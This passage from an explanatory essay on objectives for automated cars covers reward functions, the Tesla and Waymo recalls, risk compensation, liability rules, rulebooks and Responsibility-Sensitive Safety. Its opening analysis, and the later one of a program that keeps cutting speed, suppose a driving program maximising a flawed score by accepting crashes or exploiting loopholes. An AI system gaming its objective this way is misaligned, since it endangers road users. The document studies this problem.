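If progress is measured in metres, the five-point penalty for a collision cancels out only 3.3 metres of progress (5/1.5), which is less than the length of most cars. Ten steps at top speed also make up for it. On a 100-metre trip, a car that crashes halfway gets 75 points for progress and loses five, for a total of 70 before any points for speed. A parked car gets zero, so the formula fails the ordering test. The failure gets worse on longer trips, because the points for progress grow with the distance while the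 penalty stays at five.

If the unit is kilometres, the penalty for a collision cancels the reward for 3.3 km of progress. A crash halfway through the same trip now scores about −4.9, and the parked car scores higher, as it should. But a successful trip scores about 10.15, mostly from the bonus for arriving. Driving therefore scores higher on average than staying parked as long as about a third of the trips succeed, so a car that maximises this score would drive even if it crashed about twice for every safe arrival. If the points for speed were added, it would drive at an even higher crash rate.

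However, Yang and colleagues also built a planner that restricts the car to movements within separate safety limits, and they report safe driving in simulation and with a real vehicle. With these reward weights, the protection against crashes has to come largely from the planner, so a regulator who looked only at the reward function would misjudge how the car drives.

### What designers include and omit

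*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms in published driving formulas into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Many of the papers use the simplest safety term, which deducts a fixed number of points for any collision, however severe. A few formulas set different penalties for hitting pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, and one of these, for driving in crowds, increases the penalty with the square of the car's speed.

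Designers often award points for progress, measured by speed or distance travelled. The review points out that a car can earn these points while moving away from its destination. Nine of the papers left out comfort entirely. Two papers penalised hard braking, a penalty that may conflict with safety. No paper strictly enforced the speed limit. Those that included it deducted more points the further the car exceeded it, so a program could offset those deductions with points earned elsewhere. Designers also consistently overlooked fuel and other running costs.

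Most of the formulas added up their terms, so only the size of the numbers settled a conflict between safety and progress. None adapted when driving conditions changed, such as from a motorway to a city street. Abouelazm and colleagues found no established method for validating a reward function apart from Knox and colleagues' checks, which people have to carry out by hand.

Adding the missing terms is harder than listing them. Knox and colleagues first tried scoring progress as the share of the route completed. They imagined one taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both services score 0.5 on average, but they would much rather use the one that cancels. Obeying the law is also hard to score because the penalties for breaking it, such as fines, lost time and prison, have no common unit. Knox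 and colleagues suggested expressing everything in money, as transport economists do, but they knew of no driving program trained that way.

### What can an outsider infer from a recall?

Knox and colleagues describe a test for loopholes in a driving objective. The tester takes a trip on which the car did something undesirable, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the two trips' scores. If the worse trip scores higher, the objective is probably faulty. But companies rarely publish the objectives of cars on public roads, so an outside investigator has only the car's behaviour and whatever the company discloses. If a car drives past a stop sign without stopping, its objective may put too much weight on speed, its cameras may have failed to detect the sign, or its engineers may have meant it to keep going.

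Tesla intentionally programmed a "rolling stop" into its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Beta). In January 2022, the company recalled 53,822 cars because the software could take them through a junction with stop signs on every side without stopping, according to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* and Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* list the conditions for this. The driver had to have the feature switched on, and the car had to be approaching the junction at less than 5.6 miles per hour. All the roads into the junction had to have limits of 30 miles per hour or less. The software had to have a sufficient view and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

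Tesla's engineers had deliberately listed the conditions in which they thought a full stop at a stop sign was unnecessary. In those conditions, they replaced the rule on the sign with something closer to a duty to drive reasonably. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the feature, saying that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 miles per hour and continued only if the way was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022). Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, so a crash count would not have revealed any problem with it. The company disabled the feature with a software update.

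A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same software because they could behave unsafely around intersections. Fortune (2023) lists incomplete stops among the examples. Tesla had already agreed to remove the rolling stop, so a different fault may have caused these incomplete stops, though they would have looked much the same from outside the car.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation.

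Waymo had designed its software to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In August 2025, it released a version that predicted the behaviour of other road users differently. This version sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, and the police issued 12 citations for the behaviour. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for the bus. It filed the recall in December.

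This is the closest any of these cases comes to a documented fault in an objective. The software had two legitimate aims, to clear the way and to wait for the children, and it wrongly gave priority to the first. But the feature for clearing the way was older than the August release, and the problem appeared only when the predictions changed, so the faulty priorities may have been in the software for some time without doing any harm. Waymo didn't disclose in the filing whether a numerical weight, a fixed ranking or a learned pattern set the order. The account is also Waymo's own, and the company has an interest in presenting the problem as one it has found and fixed.

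NHTSA had been investigating since 17 October. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the inquiry. By late November the Austin school district had counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when pupils were travelling. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.

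The incidents continued after the update. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Atlanta's count starts before the August release, so some of those cases may have had another cause.

At least one later incident in Austin involved a human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents but can't enforce safety rules. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The car sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant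 answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. The bus's cameras would have recorded the same violation as in the autumn, although this time the software had stopped correctly and the immediate cause was the assistant's wrong answer.

Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency still has to identify the causes of the later incidents.

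None of the incidents in Austin involved a collision. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be true, and it is consistent with the company's low crash rates. But the objective of minimising crashes would have given a program no reason to stop passing buses until it hit a child.

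### Braking and approach speed

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near her primary school in Santa Monica, California, and caused minor injuries. She had run into the road from behind a double-parked car. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her, and that, according to the company's model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

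That comparison concerns how well the car reacted once the child appeared, while the balance between time and risk concerns how fast it was going beforehand. A car's stopping distance under steady braking grows with the square of its speed, so the braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 miles per hour would have stopped it completely from 15. An objective that gave slightly more weight to safety near schools might therefore have prevented the collision with the same cameras and brakes. This is only arithmetic on rounded figures, and it doesn't show that 17 miles per hour was too fast for the street. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools when children arrive and leave, including whether they keep to posted speed limits.

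Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 seem to have different kinds of causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that, on faster roads, could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross and then slow down without stopping. The car had detected the danger, so the fault probably lay in how it weighed the risk or in what it did next, though a poor estimate of the water's depth could have had the same effect. NHTSA notes that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while working on a remedy.

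The other recall concerns cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. NHTSA says the planned software fix will detect when the car is in such a zone and avoid entering one. This suggests the cars had failed to recognise the closure, in which case changing the weights would not have helped.

### When a stationary car is the problem

Other complaints are about driverless cars that block the road. During a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic because, according to Lung and Carlson, the dark traffic lights confused them. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes a Waymo car in the path of an ambulance heading to a fatal shooting. The video shows the car edging forward without clearing the way until a police officer gets in and drives it off. Waymo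 says the car immediately began a U-turn to make room. The head of the local ambulance service said his crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the car had affected any patient.

In July 2026, NHTSA said it had identified a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, reports that the agency demanded a solution from the manufacturers.

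The evidence doesn't establish that these cars are real examples of the zero-speed argument, in which a car avoids most accidents by staying still. In San Francisco, the trouble began with signals that the cars could not interpret, and engineers may have deliberately chosen stopping as the safest response to uncertainty. In Austin, by Waymo's account, the car was moving, but too slowly or awkwardly. Both could happen even with an objective that properly values other people's time.

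The software will avoid delaying an ambulance only if its objective counts that delay. A term for the car's own progress doesn't measure the delay to an ambulance behind it, and a crash count measures neither. Waymo's feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles is meant to prevent such delays, but it also sent cars past school buses. Giving the feature a higher priority might help the next ambulance, but it would also make the school bus error more likely unless the software can reliably distinguish vehicles that need room from those that need other traffic to wait.

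## How do drivers and companies change their behaviour in response?

Passengers and other road users would keep adjusting to what Waymo's cars did even if the cars could always tell an ambulance from a school bus. An objective that suits how people behave today can therefore become wrong once they react to it.

Suppose people in a town make 100 trips a day by automated car, and each trip carries 2 units of expected harm, for a total of 200. A program halves the expected harm per trip by slowing the cars down. If every passenger stayed, the total would fall to 100. But the passengers on 30 of the trips lose patience and drive themselves, at 6 units per trip. The 70 remaining automated trips account for 70 units and the 30 human-driven trips for 180, so the total rises to 250.

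If n trips switch, total harm is (100 − n) + 6n, or 100 + 5n, so slowing the cars does more harm than good once more than 20 trips switch. If 30 switch, a program that counts only the crashes of automated cars would still record a fall in harm from 200 to 70, and its score would improve further if the other passengers left too. Counting every crash in the town corrects the score, but only after the trips have switched. To choose a speed in advance, the program also needs a forecast of how many passengers would leave at each speed and how they would travel instead. If the 30 trips went by train at a risk of 0.1 each, total harm would be 73.

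Some researchers now include this choice in their models. *When Engineering Meets Economics*, a 2025 review by Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, describes earlier models that left out the demand for automated cars or fixed it in advance. In newer models, people choose between automated and human-driven cars, so the mix of traffic depends on price, safety and the law. Surveys show that people differ widely in their willingness to use automated cars. But surveys record what people expect to do, not what they actually do, so a town that wanted to replace the invented 30 with a real number would probably have to slow some cars and see who stopped using them.

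### Do people drive less carefully in safer cars?

People who keep driving may also take more risks because something has made driving safer, which is called risk compensation. The offset hypothesis in economics is that this cancels some or all of the safety benefit. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) credits Lave and Weber with proposing the hypothesis in 1970. Sam Peltzman made it famous by applying it to the American car safety rules of the 1960s. His *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) argued that the rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who had responded by taking more risks. According to *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977), Peltzman concluded that additional deaths among people outside cars offset the lives saved inside them.

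An invented example shows how that could happen. Of every 100 people killed on a road, 80 are in cars and 20 are on foot. A new device cuts a car occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 40 percent, and drivers respond by having 10 percent more crashes of every kind. Deaths in cars fall from 80 to 52.8 (80 × 0.6 × 1.1), while deaths on foot rise from 20 to 22. The total is about 75, compared with 68 if drivers had not changed their behaviour, so their response cancels about a fifth of the device's benefit. Crashes would have to rise by 47 percent to cancel all of it. Any rise in crashes leaves pedestrians worse off, because the device does not protect them.

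Peltzman's claim of a complete offset has not held up well. Robertson cited several researchers who had found that seat belts and the federal standards substantially reduced deaths in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting in figures collected over time, but the direct effects of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. Winston and colleagues note that most tests of safety policies have found offsetting but used aggregate data, such as national totals. These totals also change with drinking, incomes and the age of drivers, and they can't show whether the people in safer cars are the ones taking more risks.

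The clearest cases of large offsets come from motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. A 2010 study by Pope and Tollison, quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint in American stock car racing almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while accidents per race increased. A program that minimised accidents would have rejected that restraint. But racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to use extra safety to go faster, and they know exactly what has changed in their cars.

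Ordinary drivers now seem to offset only part of a safety measure's benefit by driving less carefully, and often only a small part. The amount probably depends on whether they notice the change. Econlib mentions studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely. Few people would do that because of a stronger door, since it makes no difference until a crash. No single offset percentage would therefore suit every measure in a program's forecast.

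People outside an automated car can also adapt to it. Di and colleagues warn that road users may become reckless if they don't bear the full consequences of their behaviour. Pedestrians who learn that robotaxis always stop might step into the road more readily. If the program then slowed the cars further to prevent accidents, stepping out would become even safer.

### Gaming a personalised limit

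If careful drivers get higher speed limits, drivers have a reason to change whatever the algorithm uses to identify careful driving. Ben-Shahar and Porat, whose proposal for personalised law Eidenmueller criticised, recognise this problem in *Manipulation* (2021). They describe people who avoid learning a skill because the law would then demand more care from them, and others who pretend to have traits that bring easier rules. A higher limit for good drivers would not discourage people from learning to drive better, and might persuade some to take lessons, but it would encourage people to pretend to be good drivers.

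Barry, Hatfield and Kominers, a law professor and two economists, examine such responses in *To Thine Own Self Be True?* (2021). One of their examples, a speed limit that a car calculates from 17 variables, is in effect a microdirective. People can lie when the system asks them something, so a tired driver could claim to have slept for eight hours. They can also change the facts themselves, or behave in a way that gives a false impression. For instance, someone could drive gently only in the month when a device is recording.

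A precise law can work worse than a crude one when people can change their circumstances to benefit from it. Barry and colleagues imagine a traffic system that gives priority to people in a hurry. Dr Garcia, a surgeon, would rather spend time at home than in traffic, so she leaves late and gets priority. Say she has to arrive at 8:00. If she leaves at 7:20, she has no priority and the journey takes 40 minutes. If she leaves at 7:40, the system clears the way and she arrives in 20 minutes, but it delays 100 other people by a minute each. She gains 20 minutes at home, while the others lose 100 minutes in total. Once she has left late, giving her priority may well be right, because a patient is waiting. But under a cruder rule that made every car take its turn, she would have left at 7:20.

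Another of their examples puts a price on the problem. A company can build either of two factories that pollute equally:

- One costs $1 million to build and $300,000 to clean up.
- The other costs $1.1 million to build and $900,000 to clean up.

Cleaning up either factory is worth $500,000 to society. A personalised law would require a clean-up only where it is worth the cost, which seems sensible if the factories already exist. But a company that knows the law in advance will build the second factory, because it can leave that one dirty and spend $1.1 million instead of $1.3 million. If a crude law required every factory to clean up, the first would be cheaper for the company to build and run. It would also cost society less, at $800,000 after subtracting the value of the clean-up, compared with $1.1 million for the second factory left dirty.

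Economists call a law incentive compatible if nobody can gain by manipulating it in ways that its makers don't want. Barry and colleagues think a personalised law is unlikely to both have this property and give the best result in every situation. Regulators would have to choose between a precise law that people manipulate and a less precise one that works roughly as intended. Barry and colleagues still expect personalised law to be a valuable tool.

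In reply to the objection that people can't game an algorithm they don't understand, Barry and colleagues argue that people will act on guesses if the reward is large enough. Some will even waste effort proving something already in the system's data, as when a keen climber signs up for a marathon to show that she is active. Businesses have already faced such behaviour. Uber customers requested rides and then cancelled them so that the company's pricing algorithm would classify them as price-sensitive. A regulator could try to detect and punish manipulation, but it would have to find out why people acted as they did, including why Dr Garcia was late.

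Drivers can manipulate a limit based on their own record much more easily than one based on the weather or the width of a road, which they can't change.

In *Algorithmic Legal Metrics* (2021), Dan Burk, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, argues that scores used in law would change what they measure even if nobody cheated. He writes that they "create their own social facts", and his main examples are credit scores and law school rankings. If insurers, employers and courts all relied on a driving score, a careful driver could come to mean someone with a high score. Drivers would monitor themselves to protect their scores, and other people would treat a low score as a defect of character. This is related to Goodhart's law, but Burk's concern is that the score would replace the ordinary idea of careful driving, even if it predicted crashes accurately. He argues that publishing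 how a score works can make this worse. Barry and colleagues find that secrecy also leads to waste, so a regulator can't solve the problem simply by publishing the formula or hiding it.

### Why negligence law doesn't limit driving

Companies try to minimise their expected costs, and accidents are only one of those costs. Suppose that a better sensor costs a carmaker $10 million and would prevent $15 million of harm. If the company expects to pay for only $6 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it saves $4 million by leaving the sensor out. If a regulator judges the company by crashes per mile, adding miles in easy driving conditions may be a cheaper way to lower that rate than installing the sensor.

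Negligence law would make the company pay the whole $15 million if a court decided that a careful maker would have fitted the sensor, so the company would fit it. But a maker that has taken every precaution the court requires pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. If it puts ten times as many cars on the road, it causes roughly ten times as many of these accidents and still pays nothing.

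In 1980, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, pointed out that courts applying negligence ask how carefully someone drove or built a car, but usually not whether the trip was worth its risk. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) works out what different liability rules would do if all cars drove themselves. In its model, society should weigh the benefits of travel against the costs of accidents and of safer cars.

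He imagines two people, A and B, who each lose $25,000 whenever their cars collide, so each accident costs society $50,000. For illustration, he assumes a very high accident rate. If A drives another 1,000 miles, the two can expect 0.015 more accidents, which cost society $750. Without any liability, A bears only his own half, $375. He will therefore make the extra trips if they are worth $500 to him, even though they cost society $750.

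Strict liability means paying for harm whether or not one was careless. It doesn't solve the problem, because A and B would each pay the other $25,000 and the payments would cancel out. Making the manufacturers pay doesn't help either. A's manufacturer would recover its expected payments by charging A $375 for every 1,000 miles, while B's manufacturer would compensate A for his own losses, so A would again face half the social cost. Shavell concludes that strict liability for manufacturers would leave accident risks the same as no liability. Even without liability, manufacturers would have some reason to build safe cars, because their customers want to avoid their own losses.

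A negligence rule does better on safety. Suppose that a car costing $1,000 more would reduce accidents between A and B from 0.15 to 0.125 a year, and that the law requires this level of safety. If A bought the cheaper car and drove 10,000 miles, he would pay $3,750 in fees to cover its maker's liability and expect $3,750 of losses of his own. If he buys the better car, he pays the extra $1,000 and expects losses of $3,125, but pays no liability fee. He therefore buys the better car, as he should. But he still drives too much, because he bears only $312.50 of the $625 that another 1,000 miles costs society.

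### Paying damages to the state

Shavell proposes that, after every accident, the owner or manufacturer of each car pay the state an amount equal to the other party's loss. A then bears his own loss of $25,000 and also pays for B's, either directly or through the manufacturer's fee, so he faces the full $50,000, as does B.

| Rule | Cost to A of an accident | Safety of the car | Miles driven |
|---|---|---|---|
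| No liability | $25,000 | Too low | Too many |
| Strict liability to the other party | $25,000 | Too low | Too many |
| Manufacturer pays the other party only if its car is too unsafe | $25,000 if it meets the standard | Right | Too many |
| Strict liability to the state | $50,000 | Right | Right |

A and B together bear $100,000 for an accident that costs society $50,000. Shavell accepts this because they are strangers who decide separately how much to drive and which cars to buy. If A prevents an accident by cancelling a trip, society saves $50,000, and A should save that much too.

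The proposal also reduces what a court needs to know. Under negligence, a court must decide whether a sensor should detect black ice, or how thoroughly a company should have tested a new material. Under strict liability, the company pays for the accidents regardless of fault, so it has its own reasons to look for worthwhile precautions. Delivery firms would also consider the danger of each route, the time of day and the weather. The state would still have to put a price on deaths and injuries, but it wouldn't have to write the objective for the driving software.

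Its most obvious problem is that victims receive nothing from the people who injured them. Shavell answers that victims can insure against their own losses, and that this insurance costs less to run than the courts. That answer is weaker for an uninsured pedestrian. He also concedes that many people regard compensation as a main purpose of accident law.

Hiding an accident also becomes profitable. If A and B don't report a collision, together they save the $50,000 they would have paid the state. Shavell expects the cars' electronic records to prevent this, if the law requires the systems to report accidents. He is less confident about using the rule for other kinds of accident, which may leave no such record.

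His main model contains only automated cars, and he expects human drivers to remain common for decades. The same rule could apply to them, because its logic doesn't depend on who is driving. Human drivers would still drive too much if they stayed under negligence law while payments to the state were required only for automated cars. Di and colleagues call the proposal "somewhat unrealistic".

A robotaxi company that owned both cars in a collision would bear $50,000 of its own losses and, if the rule applied unchanged, pay the state another $50,000. Shavell says that charging each party the full cost would make them too cautious if they made their decisions together. The state would therefore need an exception for such collisions.

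### Would more liability make driving software safer?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American "strict" product liability for design defects has moved closer to negligence, because the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. For driving software, that could mean showing what code the engineers should have written. The article considers liability without proof of fault a viable option for AI systems.

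Studies of other products give only limited support for relying on liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that some liability can bring companies closer to the right level of care, but that adding more sometimes has little or no effect on safety. Companies tend to take too little care when customers can't see how safe a product is. Shavell assumes that customers know how safe each car is, perhaps from independent tests. Passengers comparing robotaxi companies may not know this, because Waymo's competitors, unlike Waymo, mostly don't publish their mileage.

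Liability can reduce spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that provide AI systems and others that build products on them. Making the provider liable gives it a direct reason to invest in safety, but also lowers everyone's profits, leaving them less to invest. In one version of the model, the provider passes the whole cost on through higher fees and nobody's investment changes. The model is not about cars, but carmakers that buy their driving software from another company could be in a similar position.

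Di and colleagues discuss models in which liability also affects how many people choose automated cars, and therefore overall road safety. If only automated-car companies had to pay the state for every accident, they would probably raise fares, while careful human drivers would pay nothing for the harm they caused to others. Some passengers would go back to driving themselves, as they did in the town where the program slowed the cars.

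## Can constraints and priorities keep the objective in check?

Shavell's payments to the state would make crashes more expensive for a company, but it could still decide that enough fare revenue justified a crash. Any objective that combines safety with other goods in a single total allows this trade. Some engineers therefore keep safety out of the total by limiting the risk a car may take, ranking safety above everything else, or forbidding certain actions.

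### Three designs for one stopped van

An automated car comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped on a two-way street with a solid line down the middle. The car has three options, with invented delays and risks:

| Action | Delay | Crash risk (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the van leaves | 600 seconds | 0.1 |
| Cross the line and pass slowly | 15 seconds | 1 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 5 seconds | 4 |

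Let T(x) be the delay that action x causes and R(x) its crash risk. A risk limit r gives the program a problem in constrained optimisation:

minimise T(x) subject to R(x) ≤ r

If r is 2 per million, the car crosses the line, which is the quickest action within the limit. If r is 5, it squeezes past, and if r is 0.5, it waits.

A strict ranking with safety first gives a different instruction:

minimise R(x), and use T(x) only to choose between actions with equal R(x)

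The car now waits, and it would wait all week if the van had broken down.

With a list F of forbidden actions, the program must

minimise T(x) subject to x not being in F

If the list forbids only crossing a solid line, the car squeezes past inside the lane, which is the most dangerous of the three actions. If the designers also forbid passing within a metre of another vehicle, the car waits. But a list stops only the actions its designers thought of, and the program takes the quickest of the rest. Lists work best when there are few options. The filter on Interstate 24, for example, deals with only five speed limits and always leaves the algorithm at least one to choose.

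A limit or a list can also leave a program with no permitted action. If a lorry is about to hit the car from behind, every option may carry a risk above r, and the formula then has no solution.

Like the cap on accident costs in the speed example, r contains a weight on time. Crossing the line instead of waiting saves 585 seconds each time and adds 0.9 crashes per million manoeuvres, or about 180,000 hours saved per extra crash. A regulator who sets r at 0.5 rejects that trade, and one who sets it at 2 accepts it. With r at 2, the car would cross even if the van were going to leave in one minute, when crossing would save only about 14,000 hours per extra crash. Economists call the time saved by a slightly looser limit, per unit of added risk, the limit's shadow price.

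This limit also applies to one manoeuvre at a time. A fleet that passes 30,000 vans a day, with a crash risk of one in a million per pass, would have a crash about once a month even though every pass was within the limit.

### Why safety first brings back the zero

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, by Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), describes a planner for automated cars that ranks its goals strictly. The planner compares two paths on the most important goal first, and moves to the next goal only if the paths are exactly equal on the first. This is called "lexicographic" because a dictionary orders words the same way, letter by letter.

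If a program ranks any fall in risk above any delay, journey time affects its choice only when two actions are equally risky. This almost never happens, because risk varies continuously. A car at 9.9 km/h is slightly less dangerous than the same car at 10, so the program will keep lowering the speed limit until it reaches zero.

Such a ranking would also undermine traffic law. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light and the driver behind is approaching a little fast. If the program estimates that driving through the light would reduce the car's crash risk by one in ten billion, the car must drive through. Other road users could no longer rely on a red light to stop the car.

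Designers can avoid both results by treating all risks below some threshold r as equal. The program then ranks actions by how far they exceed r, and uses journey time to choose among those that don't. It makes the same choice as it would under the risk limit when some action meets the limit, and chooses the least risky action when none does. This solves the problem of the lorry, but the choice of r still implicitly sets the same weight.

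Halder and colleagues note that, in general, no set of weights reproduces a strict ranking exactly. Each level of risk would need its own stretch of the number line for all the delays that could go with it, and if risk varies continuously, there are too many levels for each to have one. Their planner avoids this problem by rounding each violation to one of a limited number of steps and combining the results into a single number, with the most important goal in the leading digits. For example, with three goals scored from 0 to 9, violations of 2, 9 and 9 become 299, which is better than 300. The rounding acts as a threshold at every level, because the planner treats any difference smaller than a step as a tie.

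Weights can also reproduce a ranking if each rule is scored only as kept or broken. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for driving software, gives each rule a weight of 2<sup>m</sup>, where m is the number of rules below it in the ranking. Four rules in strict order have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the first adds more to the score than breaking the other three together. The drawback is that a graze and a fatal crash add the same amount.

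Other designers accept an approximate ranking. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics. It sorts its rules into safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency, with weights of 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1. Only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are absolute. Safety has 1,000 times the weight of traffic law, but the controller squares each violation before applying the weight, so a legal violation only about 32 times as large as a safety violation, in the units of each rule, adds the same penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that a big enough gain on a lower goal can outweigh a safety violation.

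In simulation, the controller followed the safety and traffic rules almost as well as the recorded driving it replaced, with an average difference of 0.04 percentage points. When the researchers gave all four groups the same weight of 100 million, the difference grew to 1.03 points. Making every weight large did not help in the way that large gaps between the weights had.

### Rulebooks

Developers at the self-driving company nuTonomy wanted a ranking that regulators could write without settling every detail. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the result, called a rulebook, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds a car spends above 45 km/h, and a collision rule might measure the energy the car transfers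 to human bodies. No outcome is strictly forbidden, so the program can still choose the least bad one when all of them are terrible.

The ranking may be partial, so some pairs of rules may not be ranked relative to each other. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranking rule.

Censi and colleagues work through a conflict much like the one with the van. A car meets an obstacle in its lane and can follow one of four paths. The most important rule is not to get blocked, and the least important is to keep the path short. Between them are two rules with no order between them, staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle. A 1 marks a violation:

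| Path | Blocked | Leaves the lane | Too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| C: cross the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| D: cross it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Path A is the worst because it breaks the most important rule. C is better than D because it is shorter. But the rulebook doesn't rank B against C, so a manufacturer could choose either. If a regulator ranks clearance above lane keeping, C is the best path, and with the opposite ranking B is. When the researchers tried both rankings in their test car's planning software, the car crossed the lane boundary with the first and stayed in its lane with the second.

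The car can keep moving because getting blocked ranks as the worst violation, and passing the obstacle violates the clearance rule only if the car comes closer than a set distance. If half a metre is enough, path B may violate nothing, and the car will stay in its lane under either ranking. The distance therefore matters as much as the order of the rules. Censi and colleagues suggest learning it from data on local driving, which they consider safe as long as the most important safety rules stay at the top of the ranking.

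Developers may also reintroduce weights when two rules have equal rank, by merging the rules into a weighted sum. In one experiment, the car had to change lanes around a stationary vehicle near an intersection, and changing the weight in a merged rule changed the car's path.

The company's rulebook had about 15 rules for a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They wanted public regulation, not engineers, to set the priorities for safety and liability.

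### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye, tried to turn the legal duty of care into formulas. They call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They observe that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't prevent the surrounding cars from hitting it. Forbidding a car from ever being in that position "amounts to staying in the parking lot", so they replace the goal of avoiding all accidents with the goal of never causing one.

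The model formalises five rules of common sense. A driver must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way, must be careful where the view is limited, and must avoid an accident if it is possible to do so without causing another. For the first rule, the smallest safe distance between two cars in the same lane is

d = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ<sup>2</sup> + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)<sup>2</sup>/(2b) − v<sub>f</sub><sup>2</sup>/(2B)

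or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. During that time it may still accelerate at a rate of up to a, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the hardest braking that it expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), ρ is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 5 and B is 8.

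1. While responding, the rear car covers at most 12.5 + 0.25 = 12.75 metres and reaches 26 metres per second.
2. It then needs 26<sup>2</sup>/10 = 67.6 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in 25<sup>2</sup>/16 = 39.1 metres.
4. The safe distance is 12.75 + 67.6 − 39.1, or about 41 metres.

If the front car brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse, a rear car that responds as the model requires will never hit it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the absence of collisions along the direction of travel with a theorem prover, which is software that checks mathematical proofs. But a proof about the model can't show what B should be. The choice of B affects how many cars can use the road, as this calculation for cars 4.5 metres long shows:

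| Hardest braking expected (m/s<sup>2</sup>) | Safe distance (m) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 41 | 1,970 |
| 10 | 49 | 1,680 |
| No limit | 80 | 1,060 |

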